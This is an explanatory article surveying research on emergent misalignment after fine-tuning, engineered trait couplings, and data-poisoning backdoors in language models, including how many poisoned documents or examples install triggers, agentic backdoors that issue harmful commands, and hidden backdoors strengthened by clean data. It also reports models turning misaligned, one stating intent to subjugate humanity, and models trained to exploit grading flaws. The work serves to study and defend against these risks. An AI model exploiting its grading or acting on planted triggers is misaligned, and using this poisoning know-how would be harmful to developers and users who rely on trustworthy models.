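A checkpoint without significant misalignment may already have started to change. In the OpenAI mixtures, the persona feature rose before any misaligned answer appeared. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke misalignment, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B became about as misaligned as the fully trained one. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was less affected and behaved much like the copy trained on secure code.

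Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service may have no checkpoints to choose from. For GPT-4o, the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This reduced misalignment by about three quarters, while the model kept 97.7% of its skill at the narrow task. Training on a few hundred good examples can also reverse the misalignment.

### The form of the examples and who wrote them

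Bad advice may cause more misalignment than insecure code partly because it is closer in form to the test questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) separated form from content by rewriting advice as code and code as advice. For instance, they turned a wrong answer about blood donation into a function that applies the same wrong rule, and insecure code into a conversation in which the assistant recommends the flawed line. The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions, with an average difference of 52.5%.

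They also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each prompt was to the training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, although they reported the layer of each model that gave the best result.

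Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't adopt a general evil persona. When they simply instructed four models to be evil, harmfulness had, on average, almost no relationship with distance. But the results varied a lot between models, and for one of them, an OLMo, the relationship was as strong under the evil instruction as after fine-tuning.

Another of their results is harder to explain by a single evil character. They found the direction associated with misalignment in an OLMo model trained on insecure code, then removed it from a version of the model trained on bad medical advice instead. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%. So the two datasets had changed the model in different ways. This is evidence against one universal direction for misalignment, but Wang and colleagues had not claimed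 that there was only one. They had found ten features with different effects, which different datasets activated in different combinations.

It may also matter whether a person or a model wrote the examples. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including flawed functions from public software and poor solutions to mathematics problems, it became misaligned only where it had also become somewhat incoherent. The activation of the toxic persona feature hardly changed. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated their persona features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did.

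Human writing can also be harmful, though. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the best-rated or the worst-rated answer to each question from an online chemistry forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the worst-rated answers caused more. Since even the best-rated answers had this effect, part of it probably comes from training on text unlike the model's own, which can degrade a model regardless of content. Similarly, the OpenAI team found that when GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, the resulting models were more coherent and less misaligned.

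### Harmless behaviours that bring others with them

If fine-tuning works by strengthening a character, training on a harmless trait could strengthen the character's other traits too. There are natural examples of this. One of the datasets that Li and colleagues used consists of an assistant confessing to unpopular tastes, such as out-of-tune recorder solos, and models trained on it become misaligned. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer towards users and found that they also became more sycophantic. But in these examples, nobody knows what in the pretraining data linked the two traits.

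Hahm and colleagues created such links on purpose. They call two behaviours coupled when fine-tuning a model on one brings out the other. They invented three characters and had a language model write 1,000 documents about each, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, that gave the character two unrelated traits. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer studies quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends.

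They trained two open models on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait. The answers for Acaciawl gave the owl as the model's favourite animal and never expressed a preference for any tree.

After both stages, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions that could elicit it, depending on the character and the model. After either stage alone, the rate was 0%. One model that had learned only to show an interest in quantum mechanics wrote that it intended to subjugate humanity. A developer would have found nothing wrong by testing the model after it was trained on the documents, or by inspecting the 1,000 questions and answers.

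The effect was also fairly specific. When the researchers replaced quantum mechanics with chemistry or artificial intelligence in the second stage, or owls with cats or eagles, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. The owl result was partly built into the documents, because the instructions for writing them included the claim that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. Ordinary text seldom links two traits so insistently, and the researchers did not test how many looser mentions would be needed to produce the effect.

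These experiments support the persona explanation in a way that studies of finished models can't, because the researchers controlled whether the model was trained on documents about the character. They also show that teaching a model one harmless behaviour does not automatically teach it others. Without the documents, the model learned to express a love of owls from 1,000 examples, but none of its answers favoured acacias.

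Prompting can also bring out the second trait. When the model had been trained only on the documents, telling it to show the first trait produced the second in 45% to 56% of answers. Developers could therefore use prompts to search for couplings before they fine-tune, though they would need some idea of what to look for. In another experiment, the researchers added 1,000 documents about a different character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky. Yet after 1,000 examples of explaining science like a rubber duck, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to the relevant questions.

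## A backdoor from 250 documents in pretraining

When good and bad advice were mixed, misalignment appeared only once the bad examples made up a sizeable share of the data. Researchers studying attacks on pretraining expected the share to matter there too. They imagined an attacker who publishes web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them, usually with the aim of planting a backdoor, and asked what percentage of the training text the attacker would have to control. They call the attacker's documents poisoned and the rest clean.

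In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights, mostly poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned them as assistants. Three of their four attacks survived the fine-tuning. One of these, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) followed the same approach, also fixing the share of poisoned data in advance. It repeated the gibberish attack on a model with 1 billion weights, with a share of 0.01%.

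If an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, large models would be well protected, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per weight, which means 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 260 billion for one with 13 billion weights. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% of the smaller dataset is about 7,000 documents and 0.1% of the larger one is about 155,000. To reach the same share for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the attacker would have to plant about 12 million documents. Anthropic calls such volumes unrealistic.

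Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. Their experiments therefore could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and let their share fall as the models grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

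The backdoor was the gibberish attack from the 2024 study. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens chosen at random. Producing gibberish does little harm, and researchers can measure it during pretraining. They could not do the same for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a base model will often continue a harmful text anyway. The trigger makes no visible difference until later training has taught the model to refuse.

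To detect gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = 2^(average loss per token, in bits).

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are one, two and three bits, so the average is two bits and the perplexity is 4. On average, the text is as unpredictable to the model as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

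Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger added and once without. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the continuations by more than 50 (from 20 to above 70, for example), because by that point the text was noticeably worse. The average doesn't measure how often the trigger worked, so these results are not attack success rates, which give the percentage of triggered inputs on which a backdoor appears.

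The attack failed in every model trained with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every model size with 250. The table gives approximate results for 250 documents. The increases in perplexity are from the last part of training.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens that were poisoned | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
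| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, so together they contain 420,000 tokens, or about one in every 620,000 tokens of the largest dataset. The largest model trained on nearly 22 times as much text as the smallest, yet the attack affected it at least as strongly. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were even closer, with final increases between about 355 and 460.

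### Success follows the number of documents seen

The researchers also tested the models at regular intervals during training. Halfway through a run with 500 poisoned documents, every model had trained on about 250 of them, but the largest had trained on far more clean text than the smallest. If clean text weakened the effect of the poisoned documents, the backdoor should have appeared later in the larger models, or not at all.

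The backdoor appeared at similar points in training across the four model sizes. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to rise in all four about a quarter of the way through training. With 250, the rise began later, after roughly half to three quarters of training. The curves for the two largest models nearly coincide when plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen. In both models, the rise began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500.

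Souly and colleagues tried three numbers of documents, and 250 was the smallest that worked, but the true minimum could be lower. In the larger models, the runs with 100 documents may have ended just before the backdoor would have formed. The 600-million-weight model seems to have needed more than 100, since its perplexity rose only after about 150 to 250 documents.

Another explanation is that two effects cancelled out. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution from the extra clean text. The runs on half and twice the usual text help separate these effects because they vary the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents despite this fourfold difference in clean text, which is good evidence that dilution was weak. But these runs covered only the two smaller models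 and never used more than 40 tokens per weight.

### Why packing documents together raises the number

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. This is a more specific change than producing gibberish, because the model must still write sensible text. To save computation, they resumed training from a published checkpoint halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They used batches of 1,024 sequences. Each poisoned sequence contained a trigger at a random point, followed by 300 tokens of German.

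They varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches came (every update, every second update or every fifth). After the same number of poisoned sequences, the attack succeeded about as often when the poisoned batches were further apart, even when the model had trained on several times as much clean text in between.

Packing more poisoned sequences into each batch raised the total number needed, so Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive updates matters. At a density of 50%, 512 poisoned sequences fit into a single batch and are used in one update, whereas at 10% they are spread over about five batches, and so about five updates.

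Their explanation seems plausible. More poisoned sequences in a batch give a better estimate of which way to change the weights, but the batch still produces only one update, and the learning rate limits the size of that update. With five smaller updates, the training program recalculates the direction each time from the model's current weights.

A further experiment suggests that no fixed number of updates is enough either. The researchers took three Pythia checkpoints, from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches. They fitted a formula to the results,

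attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β),

where β measures the amount of poisoned data. They describe β as a number of samples, but the formula matches the experiment only if β counts whole batches. It then gives success rates of about 14%, 48%, 76% and 90% after one, two, three and four batches. It has no term for the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

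Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, about 16 times the 250 documents that were enough to train a model to produce gibberish. But those 250 documents were scattered through pretraining, so they would have contributed to many more updates. The two experiments used different models, behaviours and learning rates, so we can't use them to calculate how many extra examples would make up for a given reduction in updates. They do suggest that more examples can partly make up for fewer updates, and the reverse.

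The distinction would hardly matter to a real attacker because, as in the library's pretraining example, a few hundred shuffled documents are spread over nearly as many updates. Souly and colleagues saw packing have an effect only when batches contained many poisoned sequences, and they don't expect such batches in a realistic attack.

### A theory of damage to ordinary performance

The language-switching backdoor had almost no effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. After one Pythia checkpoint had trained on five fully poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones, its scores on eight standard tests were within about one percentage point of the original model's, so those tests alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

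Larger amounts of poisoned text do harm ordinary performance, and Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how that harm depends on the share. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included gibberish or sudden switches into French. They then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained without the poison:

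Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

A Δ of 0.05 means poisoning raised perplexity on ordinary text by 5%. Halder and colleagues included a trigger in their poisoned documents but did not measure whether it worked. Their theory therefore concerns damage to ordinary performance and does not predict how many documents a backdoor needs.

The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and over the course of training. This is surprising because a simple argument gives an exponent of exactly 2.

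Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its loss on clean text is ½hθ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Poisoned text pulls the weight to one side with a force g, in proportion to its share. Training then minimises approximately

½hθ² + εgθ,

which is lowest at θ = −εg/h. At that point the loss on clean text has risen by ε²g²/2h. The weight moves in proportion to ε, but the clean loss is flat near its minimum, so the damage grows with the square of ε. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of weights, provided that the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum. Any other exponent requires one of these conditions to fail.

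Smoothness fails in a simplified model that learns from data where a few rare examples are very large and carry much of the information. The probability that an example is larger than t is t⁻ᑫ, so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. A cap, τ, limits how much any one example can influence the result. Raising the cap preserves more of the information in rare clean examples, but it also gives poisoned examples more influence. The best cap balances these two effects and depends on the share of examples that are poisoned.

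The resulting exponent depends on how much data there is for each feature the model has to learn. If data are plentiful, every feature receives many clean examples along with some poisoned ones. The clean examples dilute the poison, and the damage has the form

(Aτ^−(q−1) + Bετ)².

The two terms balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q), which makes the damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

If each feature receives only a few examples, most features get no poisoned ones at all. But a feature that does receive one has too little clean data to outweigh it. The damage is then

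Kτ^−q + Cετ²,

because ε now determines how many features the poison hits, and each of them has an error that grows with τ². The best cap makes the damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). The table shows what the exponents mean when q is 2.

| Setting | Exponent | Value for q = 2 | Effect of cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | 2 | 2 | Damage falls 10,000-fold |
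| Plentiful data for each feature | 2 − 2/q | 1 | Damage falls 100-fold |
| Few examples for each feature | q/(q + 2) | 1/2 | Damage falls 10-fold |

Simulations of the simplified model matched both fractional exponents, but the link to real language models is much less secure. Halder and colleagues propose that limited training time acts as the cap, because the model learns some directions of change in the weights too slowly to finish before training stops. They found signs of the necessary spread in learning speeds in a model with 168 million weights, but other assumptions in the argument remain unproven.

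The theory and the backdoor experiments are compatible because the theory concerns performance on clean text, while the experiments test whether a backdoor was installed. Suppose that a poisoned share of 1% raises a model's perplexity on clean text by 5%, and that the exponent is 1. At the 0.00016% share in the largest of Souly and colleagues' runs, perplexity would rise by 0.0008%, far too little to notice, yet the same documents were enough to install a backdoor.

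The case with few examples for each feature also resembles a backdoor in that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to counteract what the poisoned documents teach about it. This is only an analogy, since the simplified model contains no triggers.

### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models with up to 13 billion weights. Their training datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, only about a 40-fold difference. Leading models are far larger, and a dataset on their scale, such as 26 trillion tokens, would be 100 times as large as the biggest one tested. The pattern may continue at that scale, but these experiments can't establish that.

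The researchers also did not put their models through realistic post-training. In a small-scale substitute, fine-tuning could almost eliminate the language-switching backdoor. Getting a base model to produce gibberish after a trigger therefore does not show that a backdoor would still work in a finished assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and also included the later training, using clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. This later training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent issue a harmful command whenever the trigger appeared.

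With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command for 1.4% of the test prompts. That figure is generous, because a prompt counted as a success if any of the agent's 32 attempts contained the command. It also comes from a single training run.

These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. The new documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens and still had almost no effect, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The harder behaviour and the additional training probably both contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

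Much larger amounts of poison did work. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, about 500,000 documents. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. With the other trigger, the 32-attempt figure was only 10.5%. The wording of the documents mattered even more. When they taught the same response to the more effective trigger but presented it differently, the figure was only 3.2%.

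The backdoor also survived the later training with hardly any loss. With the more effective trigger, its success rate in the 4-billion-weight model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. The rate was only 30.2% straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so a developer who tested only the base model would have underestimated the problem.

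Larger models were easier to compromise. With the same 100 billion tokens and 0.1% poison, the rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The number and share of poisoned documents were the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models or from chance variation between runs. If this trend continues at larger sizes, a bigger model might need fewer poisoned documents for the same effect.

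It is harder to tell from this study whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for complex behaviours. Hu and colleagues trained one model of each size with 50,000 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, and used more clean text for the larger models.

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
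| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three rates were not similar, as they should have been if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and they did not fall steadily, as they should have if only the share mattered. This may be due to chance, because repeated runs of the same experiment varied widely. In one set of three runs at a share of 0.1%, with the more effective trigger and 1.7 billion weights, the final success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. With that much variation, single runs can't show whether the number or the share matters.

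In the models that Souly and colleagues pretrained, 250 documents were enough for gibberish, but the more complex behaviour needed far more, so it seems clear that 250 is not a general number for backdoors. In fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same for backdoors that trigger hidden tool calls, across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-weight model, but none of those runs succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

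## A backdoor from tens of examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes so little compute that researchers can train the same model many times with very different amounts of clean data. Souly and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They taught it a harmless backdoor, which was to answer in German when a question ended with a trigger phrase of three Latin-sounding words, and in English otherwise.

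The clean examples came from a pool of 125,000 English questions with answers. To poison one, the researchers added the trigger to the question and replaced the answer with its German translation. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the translations itself, which kept the German close to what the model would naturally produce. They trained for one epoch in batches of one, so the model saw each example once and was updated after each one.

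They built datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and varied how many were poisoned. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.09% of the largest, so diluting them a hundredfold made little difference. The thresholds are approximate, because most results rest on two or three runs, and many of those for the largest dataset rest on one.

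The pattern also held for a backdoor affecting refusals, both in GPT-3.5 Turbo and in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that, in another kind of attack, 100 poisoned examples kept about the same effect as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

Fifty to ninety examples is well below the 250 documents that worked in pretraining. Batch size may be part of the reason, since a poisoned example in a batch of one doesn't share its update with clean ones. But the models, behaviours and learning rates also differed, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how much easier fine-tuning is to poison.

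### Learning rate and order

The number of poisoned examples needed depended much more on the learning rate than on the amount of clean data. OpenAI's service let customers adjust the rate through a multiplier, which Souly and colleagues had set to 2 in the main experiment. They then used 1,000 examples in all and tried multipliers from 1 to 16. The number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 at the lowest setting to 20 at the highest.

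A 16-fold increase in the learning rate reduced the number of poisoned examples needed by much less than a factor of 16, which would have cut it from 90 to about six. Larger updates can therefore replace some of the examples, but not in proportion to their size. The Llama model also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates.

The researchers also tested the order of the examples on the Llama model. Scattering the poisoned examples throughout training worked best. When they put all of them at the end, 100 were enough for a strong backdoor but 20 were not. Yet 20 worked at the start of training. That last result is surprising because clean examples that come after the poisoned ones tend to weaken a backdoor.

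Souly and colleagues concluded that the clean training must have made the model harder to poison with so few examples. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end of a run of 1,000 examples than at the end of a run of 10,000, which supports this conclusion. They had no good explanation for the effect. The number of updates that include poisoned examples can't account for it, since 20 examples packed together fill only one or two batches of 32 wherever they come in the run.

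These runs kept the learning rate constant, but developers often lower it as training goes on. When the researchers lowered it, poisoned examples placed at the end of training became much less effective, because the updates were very small by then. Poisoned examples scattered throughout training worked about as well as before.

### A curve that barely depends on the size of the dataset

Souly and colleagues summarised the GPT-3.5 Turbo results with a program that searches for simple formulas to fit a set of measurements. It produced

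success = (2/n)^(0.9^b),

where n is the number of examples in all and b is the number of poisoned ones. With no poisoned examples, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/n, which is 0.2% for a dataset of 1,000. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth. As the exponent approaches zero, success approaches 100%.

Setting success to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives

0.9^b = ln(1/0.8) / ln(n/2).

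For n = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.223/6.21, or about 0.036, and b is about 32. For n = 100,000, it is 0.223/10.8, or about 0.021, and b is about 37. A dataset 100 times as large needs only five more poisoned examples because b depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

The measured thresholds were higher than either figure. The formula gives a 97% success rate for 50 poisoned examples among 1,000, but some of the datasets needed more than 50 to pass 80%. Rounding could explain much of the gap, because a base of 0.94 also rounds to 0.9 and would give thresholds of 54 and 63, both inside the measured range. The fit is therefore better evidence for the weak dependence on n than for any exact number of examples.

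### A case where the share seems to matter

Behaviours without a trigger may not follow the same rule. In *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text that subtly encouraged a favourable view of a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They report that the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each.

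That comparison does not settle whether the number or the proportion of poisoned examples matters. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, and if 2,000 examples had already produced the full effect, another 2,000 would have added nothing even if only the number mattered. A clearer test would use the same poisoned examples with different amounts of clean data.

A reader commenting on the article gave a good reason to still expect a difference. Clean examples show the model's ordinary attitudes, so they counteract a broad change in attitude, much as good advice seemed to counteract bad advice in the misalignment experiments. They don't counteract a backdoor whose trigger they never contain.

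### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

So far, clean data has either weakened an installed behaviour or made little difference to it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor formed only because clean data was present. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, nearly always with LoRA. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

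Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. The researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German. They then had this teacher continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and used the responses that contained nothing but a list as the poisoned examples. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or none.

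The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, for ten epochs and gave it ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael, and never if it contained another name or none.

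Because the number of epochs was fixed, adding clean lists also increased the number of updates. To check whether this mattered, Clarke and colleagues trained another student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 updates, as many as in the largest mixture. It still never answered in German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The researchers also varied the share of poisoned lists while keeping the total at 30,000. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned lists, rose to 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to 0% when all of them were. A second set of runs gave only 37% at the 30% share and peaked at a slightly different share. The exact figures are uncertain, but the rate rose and then fell in both sets of runs.

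The effect also occurred without subliminal learning. In the table, each rate is for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Behaviour | Model | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72% |
| Answering like a person of the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8% | 72% |
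| Answering like a person of the 19th century | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 600 | 20,000 | at most 10% | 77% |
| Reading other digits as a 7 | Small image classifier | 500 | 9,000 | 10% | 61% |

In the poisoned examples of the 19th-century experiment, Michael asked for the name of a bird, and the answer was a now-obsolete name from an 1838 book on American birds. In the clean examples, James or Alice asked, and the answer was a name from the same book that is still in use. After training on the mixture, the models gave old-fashioned answers to Michael's questions about subjects such as energy and disease. But the AI judge that counted these answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had counted in a related set of Gemma runs and found a consistent 19th-century character in only 55% of them.

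The image classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The clean images showed the same digits with correct labels and no patch. The researchers tested the classifier on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had not poisoned. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of clean images of 0 to 4 did not strengthen the backdoor, so the extra data had to resemble the poisoned images to do so.

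### How contrast makes a general effect conditional

In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so the data don't determine which of the two goes with the German-speaking teacher. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student mostly connects the trait with the task, because the task affects the model's activations much more strongly than a single name. An ordinary question contains no number task, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better predictor.

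They express this idea in a simple statistical model. The fraction of the teacher's trait that the student connects with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c represent resistance to connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger, and c is much larger.

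With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, L ≈ 0.03 at the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. With 500 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 0.25, however much clean data there is. Unrelated data leaves L unchanged, which is consistent with the student never answering in German when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions from Alpaca.

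Activation measurements in two students also fit this account. The researchers recorded how the original model's activations changed when they instructed it to speak German. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the activations moved about 14% as far in that direction when the prompt contained Michael, and about 7% as far when it contained other names. This weak, general shift towards German was too small to affect the answers. In a student trained on 5,000 of those lists with 100,000 clean ones, the shift was about 82% for Michael and close to zero for other names.

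The same change is visible in the model's answers when the general effect is stronger to begin with. After Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, 19% to 25% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned. In other runs, Clarke and colleagues used 6,000 such examples, each with a meaningless tag, and added 30,000 general examples without the tag. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 39% to 44% of the time when the tag was present. Without it, the rate was at most 3.6%, below the original model's 4.8%, so testing without the tag would not have revealed the problem.

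The ratio of clean to poisoned examples affected how well backdoors stayed hidden in the tool-call experiments too. In *SilentCall*, 31 of 36 installed backdoors almost never activated without the trigger when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, compared with 7 of 27 when most examples were poisoned.

Contrast can also undermine a safety method called inoculation prompting. Developers take training examples that contain a bad behaviour and add an instruction requesting that behaviour, hoping that the model will not show it when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant exploiting flaws in how its work was graded, each with such an instruction. When they tested the model with the instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then replaced 776 of the examples with ordinary answers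 under a standard prompt, leaving only 194 bad examples, and the rate with the instruction rose to 15.7%. Under the standard prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

Every run in this comparison had the same number of updates, so extra training can't explain the increase. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest rate out of five, which inflates the figures a little. The instruction had become a trigger. A somewhat similar instruction also raised the rate, to 9.5%, though it never mentioned exploiting the grading.

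### How many hidden examples it takes

The number-list backdoor needed more poisoned examples than the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen3-8B gave no German answers when trained on 100,000 clean lists and 400 poisoned ones. With the same number of clean lists, it answered in German 18% of the time after 500 poisoned lists and 70% after 1,500. A likely reason for the difference is that Souly and colleagues' examples contained German answers, while the number lists contained only a faint trace of the teacher's instruction. The models and training settings also differed.

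Repeating examples worked nearly as well as adding new ones. Ten epochs over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists gave average rates of 72% and 77% in two sets of runs, while one epoch over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists gave 84%. Both methods involved 50,000 exposures to poisoned lists and about 8,200 updates.

Larger batches helped the backdoor form, which was less expected. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, it never formed in batches of 16, 32 or 64, although smaller batches gave many more updates. It formed in one of three runs with batches of 128. With batches of 256, all three runs produced some German, though one reached only 2%. The backdoor seems to need about one poisoned example per batch on average. By contrast, the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor formed in batches of one, and in the Pythia experiments, packing more poisoned examples into each batch made them less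 efficient.

For the same reason, adding clean data stopped helping beyond a certain point. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, and 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. But with 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists.

Gemma could also learn the backdoor without clean data. It did so from about 50,000 poisoned lists, and with 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time. The statistical model can't explain this result or the effect of batch size. When the researchers replaced the usual training algorithm, which adapts the size of the change for each weight, with a simpler one that doesn't, Gemma never learned to answer in German.

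Clarke and colleagues have not tested pretraining or larger language models. Their results still show that a developer could miss a backdoor by fine-tuning a small model only on suspect examples from an outside supplier and judging them harmless if nothing changed. The 5,000 number lists would pass that test, then install a backdoor when the developer mixed them with similar lists from another source.

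## How few examples undo an installed behaviour

If a few thousand bad examples can make a model broadly misaligned, good examples might reverse this. Re-alignment here means fine-tuning an emergently misaligned model on good examples until the misaligned behaviour disappears from tests. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a GPT-4o model they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code.

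### Thirty-five updates

Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a misaligned model on secure code and another on correct health advice, both in batches of four. After 35 updates, or at most 140 examples, the copy trained on secure code gave misaligned answers to 44 test questions 0.1% of the time, and the single answer counted as misaligned was ambiguous. The rate for the copy trained on health advice was 0.5%, even though health advice is unrelated to code.

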